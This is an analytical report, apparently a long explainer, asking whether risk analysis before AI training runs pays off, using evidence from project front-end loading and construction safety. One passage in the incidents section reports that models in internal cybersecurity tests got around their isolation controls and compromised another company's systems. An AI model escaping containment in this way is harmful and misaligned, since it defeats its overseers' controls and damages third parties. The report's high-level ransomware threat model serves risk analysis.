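# Does risk analysis before an AI training run reduce later safety incidents and rework?

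## What does it mean to front-load risk analysis, and when would it pay?

Front-loading risk analysis means doing it before a training run, which is one continuous, costly process of training a model. The AI developer studies how the future model could cause harm, designs tests that would reveal the danger, and plans safeguards. The alternative is to train first and deal with problems as they appear, during testing or after release. Companies that build refineries and factories face much the same choice, and call the early definition of a project front-end loading. In both fields, the case for early work rests on the belief that a plan is cheaper to change than a finished product. No study has yet tested that belief directly at an AI developer.

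### The stages of building a model

The models discussed here are general-purpose ones, such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn patterns from data and can then write, translate or program. Developing a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, labour and computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers start by collecting text, images and code from across the internet, removing duplicates and filtering out some of the harmful material. They can easily change a filter at this point, but to learn whether it is the right one, they have to train a model on the filtered data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes such experiments as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

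Pretraining uses the data to produce a base model with broad knowledge. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm corrects its errors by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Choices about data become hard to reverse at this stage because the model's core knowledge is forming. A developer who later decides that the model should never have seen a certain collection of hacking tools cannot simply remove those pages from the weights. They can repeat the run, at great expense, or try "machine unlearning", which is further training to suppress the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues describe the robustness of unlearning as a persistent problem.

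Post-training then shapes the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on chosen examples, and in reinforcement learning they reward outputs they want, such as a program that passes its tests, and penalise others. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, so a fault from this stage tends to be easier to correct than a fault in the base model. That difference has probably narrowed, because a big reinforcement learning run is now a major commitment of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in ability increasingly to post-training and to extra computation during use. In August, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it checked the model's behaviour and the safeguards in smaller runs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical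 capabilities* (2026).

Before release, the developer tests the model, adds filters and other software around it, and often lets its own staff use it. Tests are usually easy to repeat. Internal use is harder to undo, because the model may have written code and changed files that the company relies on, all of which must then be checked. After release through a website or a paid interface, the developer can still patch or withdraw the model, but it cannot undo harm that users have already suffered or caused. Once the weights are published for anyone to download, the developer can no longer patch or withdraw the copies, and users can switch off external filters and retrain the model. Bengio and colleagues name careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after such a release, so a decision made before training may determine how much protection remains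 once the weights are public.

A model goes through several training runs, so the same analysis can be early for one and late for another. For example, a study of hacking risks finished between pretraining and reinforcement learning can still change the rewards but not the pretraining data. Developers also update models by fine-tuning them further without repeating pretraining, so a flaw in a base model can pass into several later versions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable.

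### Threat models, tests and mitigations

Suppose a planned model might help an attacker write malicious software, such as a program that locks a company's files until the company pays a ransom. Risk specialists would call this ability a hazard, meaning a source of potential harm. The ability alone doesn't show how much harm will follow, so analysts begin with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a model could come to cause a given harm. In this case, a criminal group gets access to the model and gets it to write or improve the program, despite any training to refuse. The group then installs the program on a victim's network, where it runs without triggering the defences. The program locks the files, and the victim pays or loses them. The harm follows only if every step succeeds, so each step is a place where a safeguard could go.

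Analysts can put numbers on the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often someone starts such a chain of events by the probability that the whole chain succeeds and by the resulting harm. For cyberattacks, it splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. In an invented example, if 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1m of damage, the expected damage is $10m a year. If a model raises the attempts per group to eight and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $24m a year, although neither change looks large alone.

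Real figures are much harder to get. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of them, and the researchers also tested language models in the role of experts. In seven of the nine attack models, the estimated damage was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew with the difficulty of the task the AI had to master. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so for now a threat model is better for finding the critical step than for estimating the size of the risk.

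The developer then needs a test for the critical step. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking specialists which cybersecurity task a model would have to master before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malicious software in a large company by ten percentage points. A set of such tasks becomes the test, so the developer decides what a score means before seeing any result. The framework also pairs each danger threshold with a minimum standard for the safeguards. If the model scores above the threshold, the safeguards must meet that standard, and if they cannot, development stops until they do.

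The design should also settle how many attempts and which tools the model gets. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, and so underestimate what it can do. A developer that chooses these conditions after training, with a launch date near, has a motive to choose ones that make the model look less capable.

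The remaining part of the analysis is planning mitigations, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. For malicious software, the developer could leave collections of attack code out of the training data, train the model to refuse requests for it, put a filter in front of the model, or restrict the most capable version to vetted security firms. The developer has all four options only before pretraining. Safety standards rank inherently safe design above guards on a finished product, and guards above warnings, because guards can fail and people ignore warnings. Ziosi and colleagues accordingly list measures on data before measures on the model and the surrounding system. But data filters make mistakes and can degrade the data, and people who defend networks need a model that understands attack code.

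### Incidents and rework

Front-loading risk analysis is meant to reduce incidents and rework. An incident is an event in training, testing or use in which a model causes harm or breaks a set safety limit, so incidents can happen before release. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

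Rework is repeated or added work to correct a fault: retraining a model, rolling it back to an earlier version, patching it or withholding it. Planned repetition does not count, so the usual alternation between training and testing during post-training is not rework. In the running example, a criminal's successful use of the released model is an incident, and the hurried filter that follows is rework. If testers discover the skill a week before launch and the developer holds the model back for two months, there is rework without an incident. Stricter tests may lead to more rework but fewer incidents, by delaying more launches and preventing some attacks.

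### Four links that can each fail

Early analysis can reduce later incidents or rework only if the analysts find the hazard. Bengio and colleagues note that people often discover a system's unexpected abilities and tendencies only after it is complete and in use. Ziosi and colleagues add that many serious harms emerge only once a model becomes part of other products and reaches large numbers of people. Analysts who work before training also have no model to examine.

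Someone with authority must then act on the finding. Bengio and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt good practice. If they are right, companies often fail to act on findings for reasons that have little to do with science. Their judgement is weaker evidence for work before training in particular, because a simple access control at launch might have prevented some of those incidents.

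The early measure must also work, and starting earlier does not always make it work better. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when in pretraining models began to receive safety material, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. In ordinary use, the models that began to receive it midway through pretraining were the safest. When a safety-focused search procedure steered the models' answers, starting at the very beginning worked best.

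Last, the later repair or harm must outweigh the effort of the early measure, and for some hazards it will not. For example, a filter on users' requests may take about the same effort before or after training, so a developer who can install it quickly loses little by waiting to see whether the finished model needs one.

### The break-even condition

These four links combine into one formula, in which the sum runs over all the hazards that the analysis covers:

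net benefit = Σ d(p·m·L − E) − F

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| d | chance that the analysis finds the hazard and prompts action | 0.4 |
| p | chance that the hazard would otherwise materialise | 0.3 |
| m | share of the loss that the early measure prevents | 0.7 |
| L | later loss, in harm and rework | $60m |
| E | cost of the early measure | $1m |
| F | cost of the analysis, including delay | $2m |

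The formula can be derived from a single hazard. Without early analysis, the expected loss is p·L. With it, there is a probability d that the analysts find the hazard and someone acts, in which case the developer pays E and the expected loss falls to p(1 − m)L. Otherwise, the expected loss stays at p·L. The average saving is therefore d(p·m·L − E), before subtracting F, which the developer pays whatever the analysts find. The probability d covers the first two links. For example, if analysts find eight hazards in ten and the company acts on half of their warnings, d is 0.4.

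With the invented values, the early measure prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7 × $60m = $12.6m. Subtracting its $1m cost leaves $11.6m, and multiplying by 0.4 gives $4.64m. After $2m for the analysis, the gain is $2.64m. If d is only 0.1, the gain before subtracting the cost of the analysis is $1.16m, so the result is a loss of $0.84m. The analysis breaks even when d is about 0.17. If d stays at 0.4 and only one other value changes, it breaks even when m is 1/3, p is about 0.14 or L is about $29m.

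F counts once, however many hazards the analysis covers. At a d of 0.1, covering two separate hazards of this size would be worth $2.32m, turning the loss into a gain of $0.32m. Adding the two benefits overstates the total, though, if one retraining run would have repaired both faults. Overreaction also lowers the return in the formula. If p is 0.02, the measure costs $1m but prevents an expected loss of only $0.84m, so good analysts would advise the developer to leave that hazard alone for the moment.

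Evidence on d comes from comparing the dangers that developers foresaw with those that testers and users later met, and from what companies did with the warnings they had. Experiments that add safeguards at different points in training inform m. The incidents and postponed releases of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of p and L, and research on software faults informs how far L exceeds E when a repair comes late. Studies of refineries, plants and buildings compare early planning with final costs or accidents, so they reflect the net effect of all these terms rather than any one of them, and they come from other industries.

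F depends heavily on timing. Campos and colleagues argue that much of the analysis doesn't require a finished model, and that developers can avoid delay by doing it before training. F is then mostly salaries. If thousands of chips sit idle while analysts finish, the cost of the delay may make up most of F.

L should include only losses that early analysis could have prevented. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and reported "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems, but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their outputs. If a developer would have needed the same monitoring anyway, early analysis could have saved it the interruption but not that computing power.

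Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, since it doesn't handle effects on the public or unquantifiable harms well. In the formula, the problem lies in p and L, because multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss can produce almost any answer. The result also depends on whose losses L includes. Suppose the developer bears $20m of the $60m loss, and the companies whose files the criminals lock bear the rest. The risk analysis still produces a net gain of $2.64m for everyone combined, but the developer has a net loss of $0.72m.

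## Do capital projects that are better defined before construction overrun less?

On average, they do. Refineries, factories and public buildings that start construction with a fuller plan tend to stay closer to budget, and researchers have found this in samples of a few dozen to several thousand projects. None of these studies assigned the amount of planning at random, so some of the difference may come from better teams or easier projects.

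### Stages, gates and the influence curve

*The Elements of Project System Excellence* (Merrow, 2002) divides front-end loading (FEL) into three stages, all before the owner commits the money to build. Merrow founded Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy that rates companies' projects against one another.

Suppose an oil company wants to sell cleaner diesel. In FEL 1, it works out what the business needs, and it may find that buying the fuel from another refinery costs less than building anything. In FEL 2, it compares sites and technologies and chooses one of each. In FEL 3, engineers design the unit in detail, while planners decide who will build it, the order of the work, and who will start it up. Merrow found that companies were fairly good at FEL 2 and worst at FEL 1.

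Each stage ends at a stage gate, a decision point that a project can pass only when specified work is complete. Managers can stop the project there, send it back, or release enough money for the next stage. The last gate is the final investment decision, which releases the full construction budget. *Front-End Loading in the Oil and Gas Industry* (van der Weijde, 2008), a Delft University of Technology master's thesis about projects at Shell, says the cost estimate should be accurate to within about 10% by then, compared with 25% at the end of FEL 2. The thesis puts the cost of this early work at 1 to 7% of a project's capital spending.

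A gate review is useful only if someone is prepared to hold the project back. Shell's internal reviewers demanded serious corrections to the schedule in about half of the gate reviews that van der Weijde examined, and to the cost estimate in a third. For *Front End Loading* (2016), Newman, Begg and Welsh interviewed 34 senior people at six oil and gas companies. More than 80% of them called front-end loading very important, yet none required a project to reach a particular benchmark score before going ahead. Some doubted that outside consultants knew their project well enough, and some thought the scoring worked best for proven designs. A warning that managers ignore saves nothing, so it doesn't count towards d in the break-even formula.

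The usual case for early work relies on a graph with two curves. Breuker (2018), in *Phase Gate Implementation of Project Definition Rating Index (PDRI)*, reproduces a version where the owner's influence over the project starts high and falls, while expenditure starts low and climbs. An engineer can move a pump on a drawing in minutes. Once a crew has poured the foundation and connected the pipes, moving it requires new concrete and pipework and delays everyone waiting to work nearby. Westney and Dahl, in *‘Enhanced front-end loading’ aims for assurance in project planning*, trace the graph to a 1986 report by the Construction Industry Institute, a research consortium of owners, contractors and suppliers at the University of Texas.

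The curves illustrate an idea rather than measured data, so they cannot show how much a given month of planning is worth. They also don't show that a team knows the least when it has the most influence. Van der Weijde cites the project researcher Engwall's objection that goals set in advance are only "qualified guesses about the future". Merrow partly agrees, saying that high-technology projects always need some changes during construction.

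### Two ways to score a plan

IPA measures how well a project is defined with its FEL Index. An IPA consultant runs a workshop with the project team and scores the project from 3 (fully defined) to 9. According to van der Weijde, the score has three equally weighted parts, though IPA does not publish the full calculation.

Site factors include soil data, equipment layout, environmental and safety requirements, and the supply of local labour. A team that skips the soil survey may find out halfway through construction that it needs deeper foundations. Engineering status covers how far the drawings, equipment specifications and cost estimate have progressed, and whether the people who will operate and maintain the plant have accepted them. Execution planning covers contracts, staffing, start-up and a single schedule for all the work. For an existing refinery, that schedule has to show when running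 units must shut down so that workers can connect the new one.

The Construction Industry Institute's alternative is the Project Definition Rating Index (PDRI), which anyone on a project team can use. The institute's *Project Definition Rating Index (PDRI) for Industrial Projects* (1996) introduced the version for industrial plants, which has 70 elements in 15 categories, ranging from business objectives and site information to procurement strategy. The team rates each element from 1 (complete definition) to 5 (incomplete or poor definition), or 0 if it doesn't apply. A score sheet converts each rating into points according to the element's weight. A project with the worst rating on every element gets about 1,000 points, and the institute regards 200 or less as good.

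The version for buildings works in the same way, with 64 elements and different weights. Three of its elements carry these points:

| Element | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and site design | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Architectural design | 1 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Structural design | 1 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 18 |

A laboratory project might have a nearly finished floor plan, large gaps in the site drainage design and no structural design. The team would rate architectural design 2, site design 4 and structural design 5, which gives 7 + 11 + 18 = 36 points out of a possible 54. Improving structural design to a rating of 2 would cut the total to 23. The team can therefore see which unfinished work adds most to the score.

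The 200-point mark is hard to meet. These three elements belong to a category of eight with a maximum of 122 points, and a rating of 2 on all eight adds up to 37 points, or 30% of the maximum. If the other categories are similar, a project with only minor gaps everywhere would score around 300. The National Academies' *PDRI for Buildings Score Sheet* lists up to 214 points for business strategy alone, so a building project without one would score above 200 however good its drawings are. The FEL Index has no counterpart to this section of the PDRI, according to Van der Weijde, so a thoroughly planned plant that nobody needs could get a good FEL Index.

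The weights are based on the judgement of 69 experienced project managers, architects and engineers, who ranked the elements by importance for the Construction Industry Institute's *Development of a Project Definition Rating Index (PDRI) for Building Projects* (1999). The institute then checked the index on 33 completed projects and found that those scoring below 200 points had been significantly more successful. That supports the total score as a rough guide, but 33 projects are far too few to test 64 separate weights.

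### The record on cost and schedule

An overrun is the gap between a project's final cost and its estimate. Suppose two companies build identical plants. The first estimates $100m and spends $110m, while the second estimates $130m and spends exactly that. The second has no overrun, but it paid $20m more. Better planning could therefore reduce overruns just by making estimates more realistic, which helps whoever sets the budget but saves nothing on construction. Evidence on cost effectiveness, meaning cost compared with similar projects, is more relevant to the question of rework.

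The Construction Industry Institute began its first large study in 1991, covering chemical plants, power stations, refineries and other industrial projects worth $3.4bn in total. *Using PDRI for project risk management* (Wang and Gibson, 2002) describes how the researchers surveyed companies and built an index of how much planning effort went into each project. Projects with more planning effort came closer to their targets for cost, schedule and plant output. They also spent less on average on change orders that altered the scope, which is more direct evidence on rework than the overruns are. A presentation from EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, puts the savings from a high level of planning effort at 20% in cost and 39% in schedule. Both figures come from comparing different projects, so calling them savings assumes that the planning caused the difference.

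Wang and Gibson then used the PDRI to examine 62 industrial projects and 78 building projects, worth about $5bn in total. People who had worked on each project rated, from memory, how complete its definition had been just before detailed design. The researchers converted these ratings into scores and compared them with cost and schedule overruns. In both groups, better-defined projects had significantly smaller overruns in cost and schedule.

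For industrial projects, differences in the score accounted for 23% of the variation in cost performance (an R² of 0.23). The other 77% reflects errors in the scores and everything else that affects cost performance, such as strikes, bad contracts and changing prices. The correlation, about 0.48, is substantial for a single score that a team can work out before construction, but the score is much less useful for forecasting an individual project. Predicting each overrun from the score would typically give errors only about 12% smaller than guessing the average every time. R² also doesn't measure how many dollars a 100-point improvement is worth.

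*Scope Definition of Air Force Design and Construction Projects* (Dicks, 2016) comes closer to having a comparison group. It compared 100 US Air Force military construction projects that used the PDRI with 163 that did not. Costs and schedules grew significantly less in the projects that used it. This comparison is more relevant to a manager than one based on scores, because a manager can require a team to use a planning tool but not to score well on it. All the projects had the same owner and went through the same approval process.

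The largest sample by far comes from IPA. *The Path to Better Site and Sustaining Capital Projects* (Marton, 2025) draws on more than 4,500 projects to replace ageing equipment, respond to regulations or improve production at existing industrial sites. Over the latest five years, projects whose definition IPA rated Good or Best Practical, its top two bands, were 15% more cost effective than those it rated Poor. The better-defined projects spent 8 to 9% of their total cost on definition, about three percentage points more than the others. If better definition caused the whole difference, it would return about five times the extra spending.

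Only 13% of the projects reached the top two bands before construction began, and 58% were Poor or Inadequate. Marton calculates a saving of $30m on a portfolio of $200m, but a company would save that much only if all its projects started out poorly defined. If 58% of the money were in such projects, raising them to Good would save about $17m, plus any savings from improving those in the middle.

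Results at Shell were more mixed. Van der Weijde compared IPA's ratings with the outcomes of up to 44 completed projects. Projects with a better FEL Index tended to have more accurate cost estimates and higher overall success ratings, which combined cost, schedule and safety. The study found no significant link between the index and cost effectiveness, schedule accuracy or total project time. Well-defined projects took longer to plan, and van der Weijde concludes that they made up the time during construction. With so few projects, though, the study could easily have missed a real delay.

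The small sample also weakens the positive results. Van der Weijde tested dozens of combinations of planning measures and outcomes and reported any that passed a 10% significance threshold, which one in ten tests of unrelated measures would pass by chance. Shell's projects were also similar to each other: more than 65% had an FEL Index between 4 and 5, and fewer than 10% had one above 5.75. With so few badly planned projects, the study was unlikely to detect how bad planning affects cost, so its failure to find a link between planning and cost effectiveness doesn't contradict IPA's 15%. It does suggest that a company that already plans well may gain less from planning more.

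A master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a much stronger relationship. *Validation of the Project Definition Rating Index (PDRI) for MIT building projects* (Ubach de Fuentes, 2004) reports an R² of 0.957 between PDRI scores and cost performance. That would leave less than 5% of the variation for weather, prices, contractors' mistakes and all other factors. Projects by a single owner may well vary less than those of many companies, but the sample size needs checking first. The MIT building programme officially began in 2000, so probably only a few large buildings had gone from planning to completion by 2004.

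A straight line fits any two points perfectly, and a close fit can easily arise by chance when there are very few projects. With three projects and no real relationship, an R² of 0.957 or higher would still occur about 13% of the time, and with four projects about 2% of the time. With 20, chance would be a very poor explanation. The abstract attributes the close fit to an improved methodology and also proposes new weights. If the author chose either of them after seeing these projects' costs, the fit partly results from that choice, and only new projects could test it. Until someone has checked the number of projects and how the method and weights were chosen, the 0.23 from 62 projects is the better guide.

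### How much of the difference comes from planning?

Wang and Gibson may overstate the link between project definition and overruns, because their respondents scored each project from memory, already knowing how it had turned out. An engineer who spent a year dealing with an overrun may well remember the original plan as incomplete, while one whose project went smoothly remembers it as complete. The scores would then partly reflect the overruns they are meant to predict. Scoring each project before construction and withholding the scores until the project ended would solve this.

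Companies also volunteered their projects, which could distort the result in either direction. A company might leave out its worst failures or offer projects that make its planning department look good. The PDRI studies are not fully independent, either. Wang and Gibson took some of their projects from earlier PDRI research, and Gibson, who helped develop the index, advised Dicks on the Air Force study.

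IPA's figures avoid some of these problems, because outside analysts rate the projects and the sample is large. But IPA sells those ratings, along with training and advice on improving them, and it invites readers to get in touch about its services in the same newsletter that contains the 15% figure. The figure may still be right, since large oil companies give IPA their data and pay for the comparisons, which they would have less reason to do if the ratings were worthless. More importantly, outsiders cannot examine the data to see whether the well-defined projects were also smaller, simpler or better staffed. Marton notes that the practices in the article pass a 5% significance test, but with thousands of projects even a misleading comparison can pass one.

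Confounding is probably the most serious difficulty: a third factor may affect both the amount of planning and the outcome, distorting the apparent link between them. An able team may write a better plan and also manage construction better. An easy project is simpler to define and build. Owners in a hurry may cut planning short and then pay for overtime, which raises costs however good the plan was.

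Marton's own findings make the staffing explanation hard to dismiss. At the sites with the best planning, specialists such as cost estimators and schedulers left their roles at most half as often as elsewhere, and project managers were less likely to be doing several jobs at once. In the same newsletter, IPA's Aditya Munshi reports that turnover of key people raises cost growth by 24% in projects that are already short of staff, which is more than the 15% difference between good and poor planning. At Shell, cost effectiveness tracked the project team's rating but not the FEL Index.

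The team probably has some of its effect by improving the plan. A team that includes the future operators can notice during design that a valve is out of reach, and correcting the drawing then prevents rework. In that case, planning still saves the money, but only a capable team can do it well. A company that told an understaffed team to complete the same forms might get much less than 15%.

The Air Force comparison is less open to this objection. The Air Force adopted the PDRI in 2008 and later made it compulsory, so project teams were not entirely free to choose whether to use it. But if most of the projects without the tool came earlier, construction prices and rules were also different then, and an average difference between the two groups could reflect those changes as well as the planning.

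Planning is supposed to save money mainly by preventing late changes, which are changes to the design made after the project has been authorised. Van der Weijde quotes figures from a 2008 IPA document on pharmaceutical projects. Late changes affected 40% of the projects with the best definition and 80% of those with fair definition. Costs deviated from the estimate by an average of 20% in projects with late changes and 5% in the rest.

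If late changes had the same effect however well a project was defined, the average deviation would be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11% for the best-defined projects and 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17% for the fairly defined ones, a gap of six percentage points. IPA reports 0% and 15%, a gap of 15 points. So either late changes have a larger effect on less well-defined projects, or most of the gap comes from something else, such as the quality of the estimates or the team. The figures may also come from different sets of projects, which readers could check if the data were open.

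Late changes were common even at Shell, where 64% of the projects had them. Projects with late changes had worse cost performance and less accurate schedules, but according to the project reviews that van der Weijde read, the changes usually made the finished plant more valuable to the business. Counting every late change as a planning failure would overstate the waste, because a company may discover a better design during construction and sensibly decide to pay for it.

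Planning probably causes part of the difference. The studies have different weaknesses but mostly agree, the fall in change orders fits the proposed mechanism, and the Air Force result is hard to explain by able teams alone. The 15% is better treated as a rough upper estimate of what a typical owner would gain by moving from poor to good planning, since the staffing differences would tend to inflate it.

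### Decades of planning and persistent overruns

If front-end loading works, projects should have become more predictable as it spread. Westney and Dahl, consultants to the oil and gas industry, argue that this has not happened. Companies have invested heavily in stages and gates for decades, but large projects still tend to exceed their budgets and finish late.

Westney and Dahl's explanation is that companies mistake a complete plan for a correct one. For example, a scheduler planning a refinery in a developing country that will need thousands of foreign construction workers might assume that visas will take as long as they did for the last project, in a European industrial park. The schedule would be complete and pass the gate, but it would be wrong by months. Westney and Dahl think the gates can make such errors more likely, because a team that has finished every required document feels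 it has done everything right and stops looking for risks outside its control, such as rising prices or new regulations. An AI developer could make the same mistake by completing every test plan on the assumption that the next model will fail in the same ways as the last one.

Westney and Dahl propose adding independent reviews and harder questions at every stage. They sell independent risk assessments and give no figures showing that projects using their approach do better. The Construction Industry Institute's *PDRI* (2019) moves in a similar direction by adding a separate rating for accuracy, which covers the conditions in which the team plans. The institute reports 24% better project certainty for projects that rate high on both completeness and accuracy than for those that rate low on both. Because the two groups differ on both ratings, the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy adds.

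IPA was once more optimistic. In 2002, Merrow said that about 20% of projects in the process industries met all the objectives promised at authorisation, up from about 6% fifteen years earlier. He said that only 2% of projects that had completed the front-end work failed to deliver. By his account, the problem was that most companies did not finish the front-end work.

By 2025, IPA agreed that predictability had got worse. Munshi writes, in the newsletter that carries Marton's article, that the execution speed of large projects had fallen by about 20% over two decades and the average delay had roughly doubled to about 18%. Average cost growth was only about 4%. Projects of up to $50m came in under their estimates, while larger ones went over. Munshi blames a decline in good practice, including weaker project teams and controls. Execution planning is the weakest of the three parts of the FEL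 Index, and Munshi thinks this is probably why schedules have suffered more than costs.

Declining project definition could explain worse outcomes better at existing industrial sites than on large projects. At existing sites, Marton found that the average FEL Index had worsened over five years and fallen well into the Poor band, so IPA's theory would predict worse outcomes there. For large projects, however, Munshi reports that the index had stayed in the Fair band for more than a decade without improving, so it cannot explain much of a doubling in delays. Team integration has declined, but only since 2020, too late to account for most of a two-decade trend. Munshi also mentions inexperienced managers, staff shortages and a 30% rise in project prices, any of which could delay even a well-planned project.

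Falling averages are compatible with both positions because they mix well-planned and badly planned projects. A better test would compare only the projects that IPA rated Best Practical, from 2005 and from 2025. If the 2025 projects finish on time as often as the 2005 ones, the practice is still sound and companies are following it less, as IPA believes. If they run late more often, a high score protects a project less than it once did, and Westney and Dahl's distinction between complete and correct plans becomes a more likely explanation.

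## Do better-defined construction projects have fewer accidents?

Better-defined projects seem to have fewer accidents, but the evidence is weaker than it is for cost. The main study comes from IPA, the consultancy behind the FEL Index, and it shows a correlation. Studies of laws that require safety planning at the design stage have found no clear fall in injuries.

A project can stay within its budget and still be dangerous, for example if the contractor saves money by doing without scaffolding. A project might also go over budget because the owner added unplanned guardrails. Van der Weijde's results at Shell don't show whether better-defined projects have fewer accidents, because the study's success rating combined safety with cost and schedule.

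### Drug plants and refineries

IPA's *Why Does Construction Safety Suffer In Pharmaceutical Projects* compares 238 pharmaceutical projects from 15 companies with 2,789 refining and chemical projects from 74 companies. It measures how often recordable incidents occurred, meaning work-related injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid. All the projects were recent, and each took more than 10,000 hours of work on site (about five workers for a year), because smaller projects can easily avoid injuries by luck. The two groups were similar in cost and type of project.

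IPA left out projects in the Middle East and Asia, where reported incident rates were so low that it considered underreporting the only explanation. Including them could have distorted the result. If contractors in a region underreport injuries and its projects also happen to be poorly defined, the data will make poor definition look safer than it is.

In every industry, projects that went ahead with Inadequate definition (the bottom band of IPA's scale) had significantly more incidents than those with Best Practical definition (the top band). Pharmaceutical projects were on average less well defined than the others, and IPA thinks this partly explains their worse safety record.

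The link remained after IPA controlled for the type of process and project, the project's size, the form of contract and how the owner set targets. Civil engineering projects were more dangerous in every industry, so they couldn't explain the gap. Ambitious cost or schedule targets had no correlation with safety, which counts against the rival explanation that owners in a hurry both plan too little and push crews into accidents.

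These controls don't cover the quality of the people involved. Every good practice IPA measures correlated with fewer incidents, plausibly because well-run companies do all of them. New technology could also confound the result. IPA's *Improving Capital Project Safety Performance* lists it as a source of safety risk, and it probably also makes a project harder to define.

IPA thinks better planning also prevents accidents by reducing late changes. Suppose a crew has already put up the steel frame for a tank when the designers decide to make the tank larger. Workers then have to cut out beams high above the ground, without the preparation that went into the original job and perhaps while pipefitters work below.

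About two-thirds of the pharmaceutical projects had at least one major change after authorisation, compared with half of the other projects. These late changes can explain only a limited part of the safety gap. If having a late change doubled a project's incident rate, the average rate would be 11% higher in the pharmaceutical group than in the other group (1.67 versus 1.5 times the rate without late changes). Even if incidents happened only on projects with late changes, the pharmaceutical rate would be a third higher. Both calculations assume that projects are the same size and that late changes have the same effect in both groups.

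IPA concedes that its practices cannot explain the whole gap. It suggests that refineries and chemical plants are so dangerous to run that their owners have developed strict safety habits, which carry over to construction. A company with such habits may also insist on a complete design before it starts building. Some of the apparent benefit of planning would then come from those habits.

Contractors' preparation can help to predict their injuries. *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators* (2016) used data on the precautions of 261 oil and gas contractors to estimate their injury rates. The estimates correlated at 0.73 with the actual rates and 0.53 with the severity of the injuries. However, the study covers contractors' safety measures rather than how well the owner had defined the project, and careful contractors may differ from careless ones in many other ways.

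### Removing hazards at the design stage

Designers can also remove a hazard before anyone arrives on site. For example, if an architect makes the wall around a flat roof at least 42 inches (107 cm) high, it doubles as a guardrail for everyone who works there.

Behm's *An Analysis of Construction Accidents from a Design Perspective* (2006) examines 450 reports of deaths and disabling injuries on US construction sites. About half came from workplace safety inspectors in California, Oregon and Washington. The rest came from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which investigates selected deaths to learn how to prevent similar ones.

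For each accident, Behm asked whether permanent features of the structure had contributed, whether a design measure from earlier research would have reduced the risk, and whether some new measure could have prevented the accident. A yes or maybe to any of these linked the accident to design. Behm found a link in 151 cases, about a third of the total:

| Reports | Cases | Linked to design | Share |
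|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths investigated by NIOSH | 224 | 94 | 42% |
| Deaths in state inspectors' files | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Disabling injuries in state inspectors' files | 189 | 42 | 22% |

Nearly half of the linked cases were falls. In one, a worker tripped and fell through a skylight, and Behm judged that a guardrail or a domed skylight with shatterproof glass might have saved the worker's life. In 15 cases, the suggested measure was to mark overhead power lines on the drawings.

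The figures measure how often a safer design was conceivable, and designers would have thought of one less often than that. Behm knew how each worker had died before looking for a remedy. The skylight's designer would have had to pick it out in advance from hundreds of other features, most of which never hurt anyone. Permanent features of the structure contributed, or may have contributed, in only 22 of the 450 cases. Most of the other links to design depend on Behm finding a change that would have helped.

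Some of those changes were not available to the designers at the time. Behm devised 30 new measures while studying these accidents. The established measures come from research published in 1996 and 1997, but the NIOSH reports go back to 1990. In a fairer test, designers would review the drawings of old projects without knowing which had accidents, and researchers would count the hazards they found and their false alarms.

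Behm (2004), in *Establishing the Link between Construction Fatalities and Disabling Injuries*, notes that inspectors did not specifically collect information about the period before construction, and that the files lacked interviews with designers. NIOSH also chose which deaths to investigate according to its priorities, which at times included roofers and steel erectors, so the 42% figure from its investigations may not apply to construction deaths in general.

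Even if the 42% figure is correct, it is an upper limit on the share of deaths that design could prevent. Suppose designers recognise half of those hazards, owners approve half of the proposed changes, and the changes work 70% of the time. Design would then prevent 0.42 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 7%, of deaths.

US designers also had reasons not to look for these hazards. Behm reports that they feared lawsuits from injured workers if they took on responsibility for site safety. Their codes of ethics covered a building's future users but not construction workers.

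### When governments require the analysis

A 1992 European Union directive requires the people in charge of a construction project to consider workers' safety during design and to have a safety plan before work starts on site. *Prevention Through Design* (Martínez Aires, Rubio Gámez and Gibb) compared accident rates in 15 countries around the time each adopted the rules, between 1994 and 1999, with the rates in 2005. Rates fell in 11 countries, by an average of 28%, and rose in the other four.

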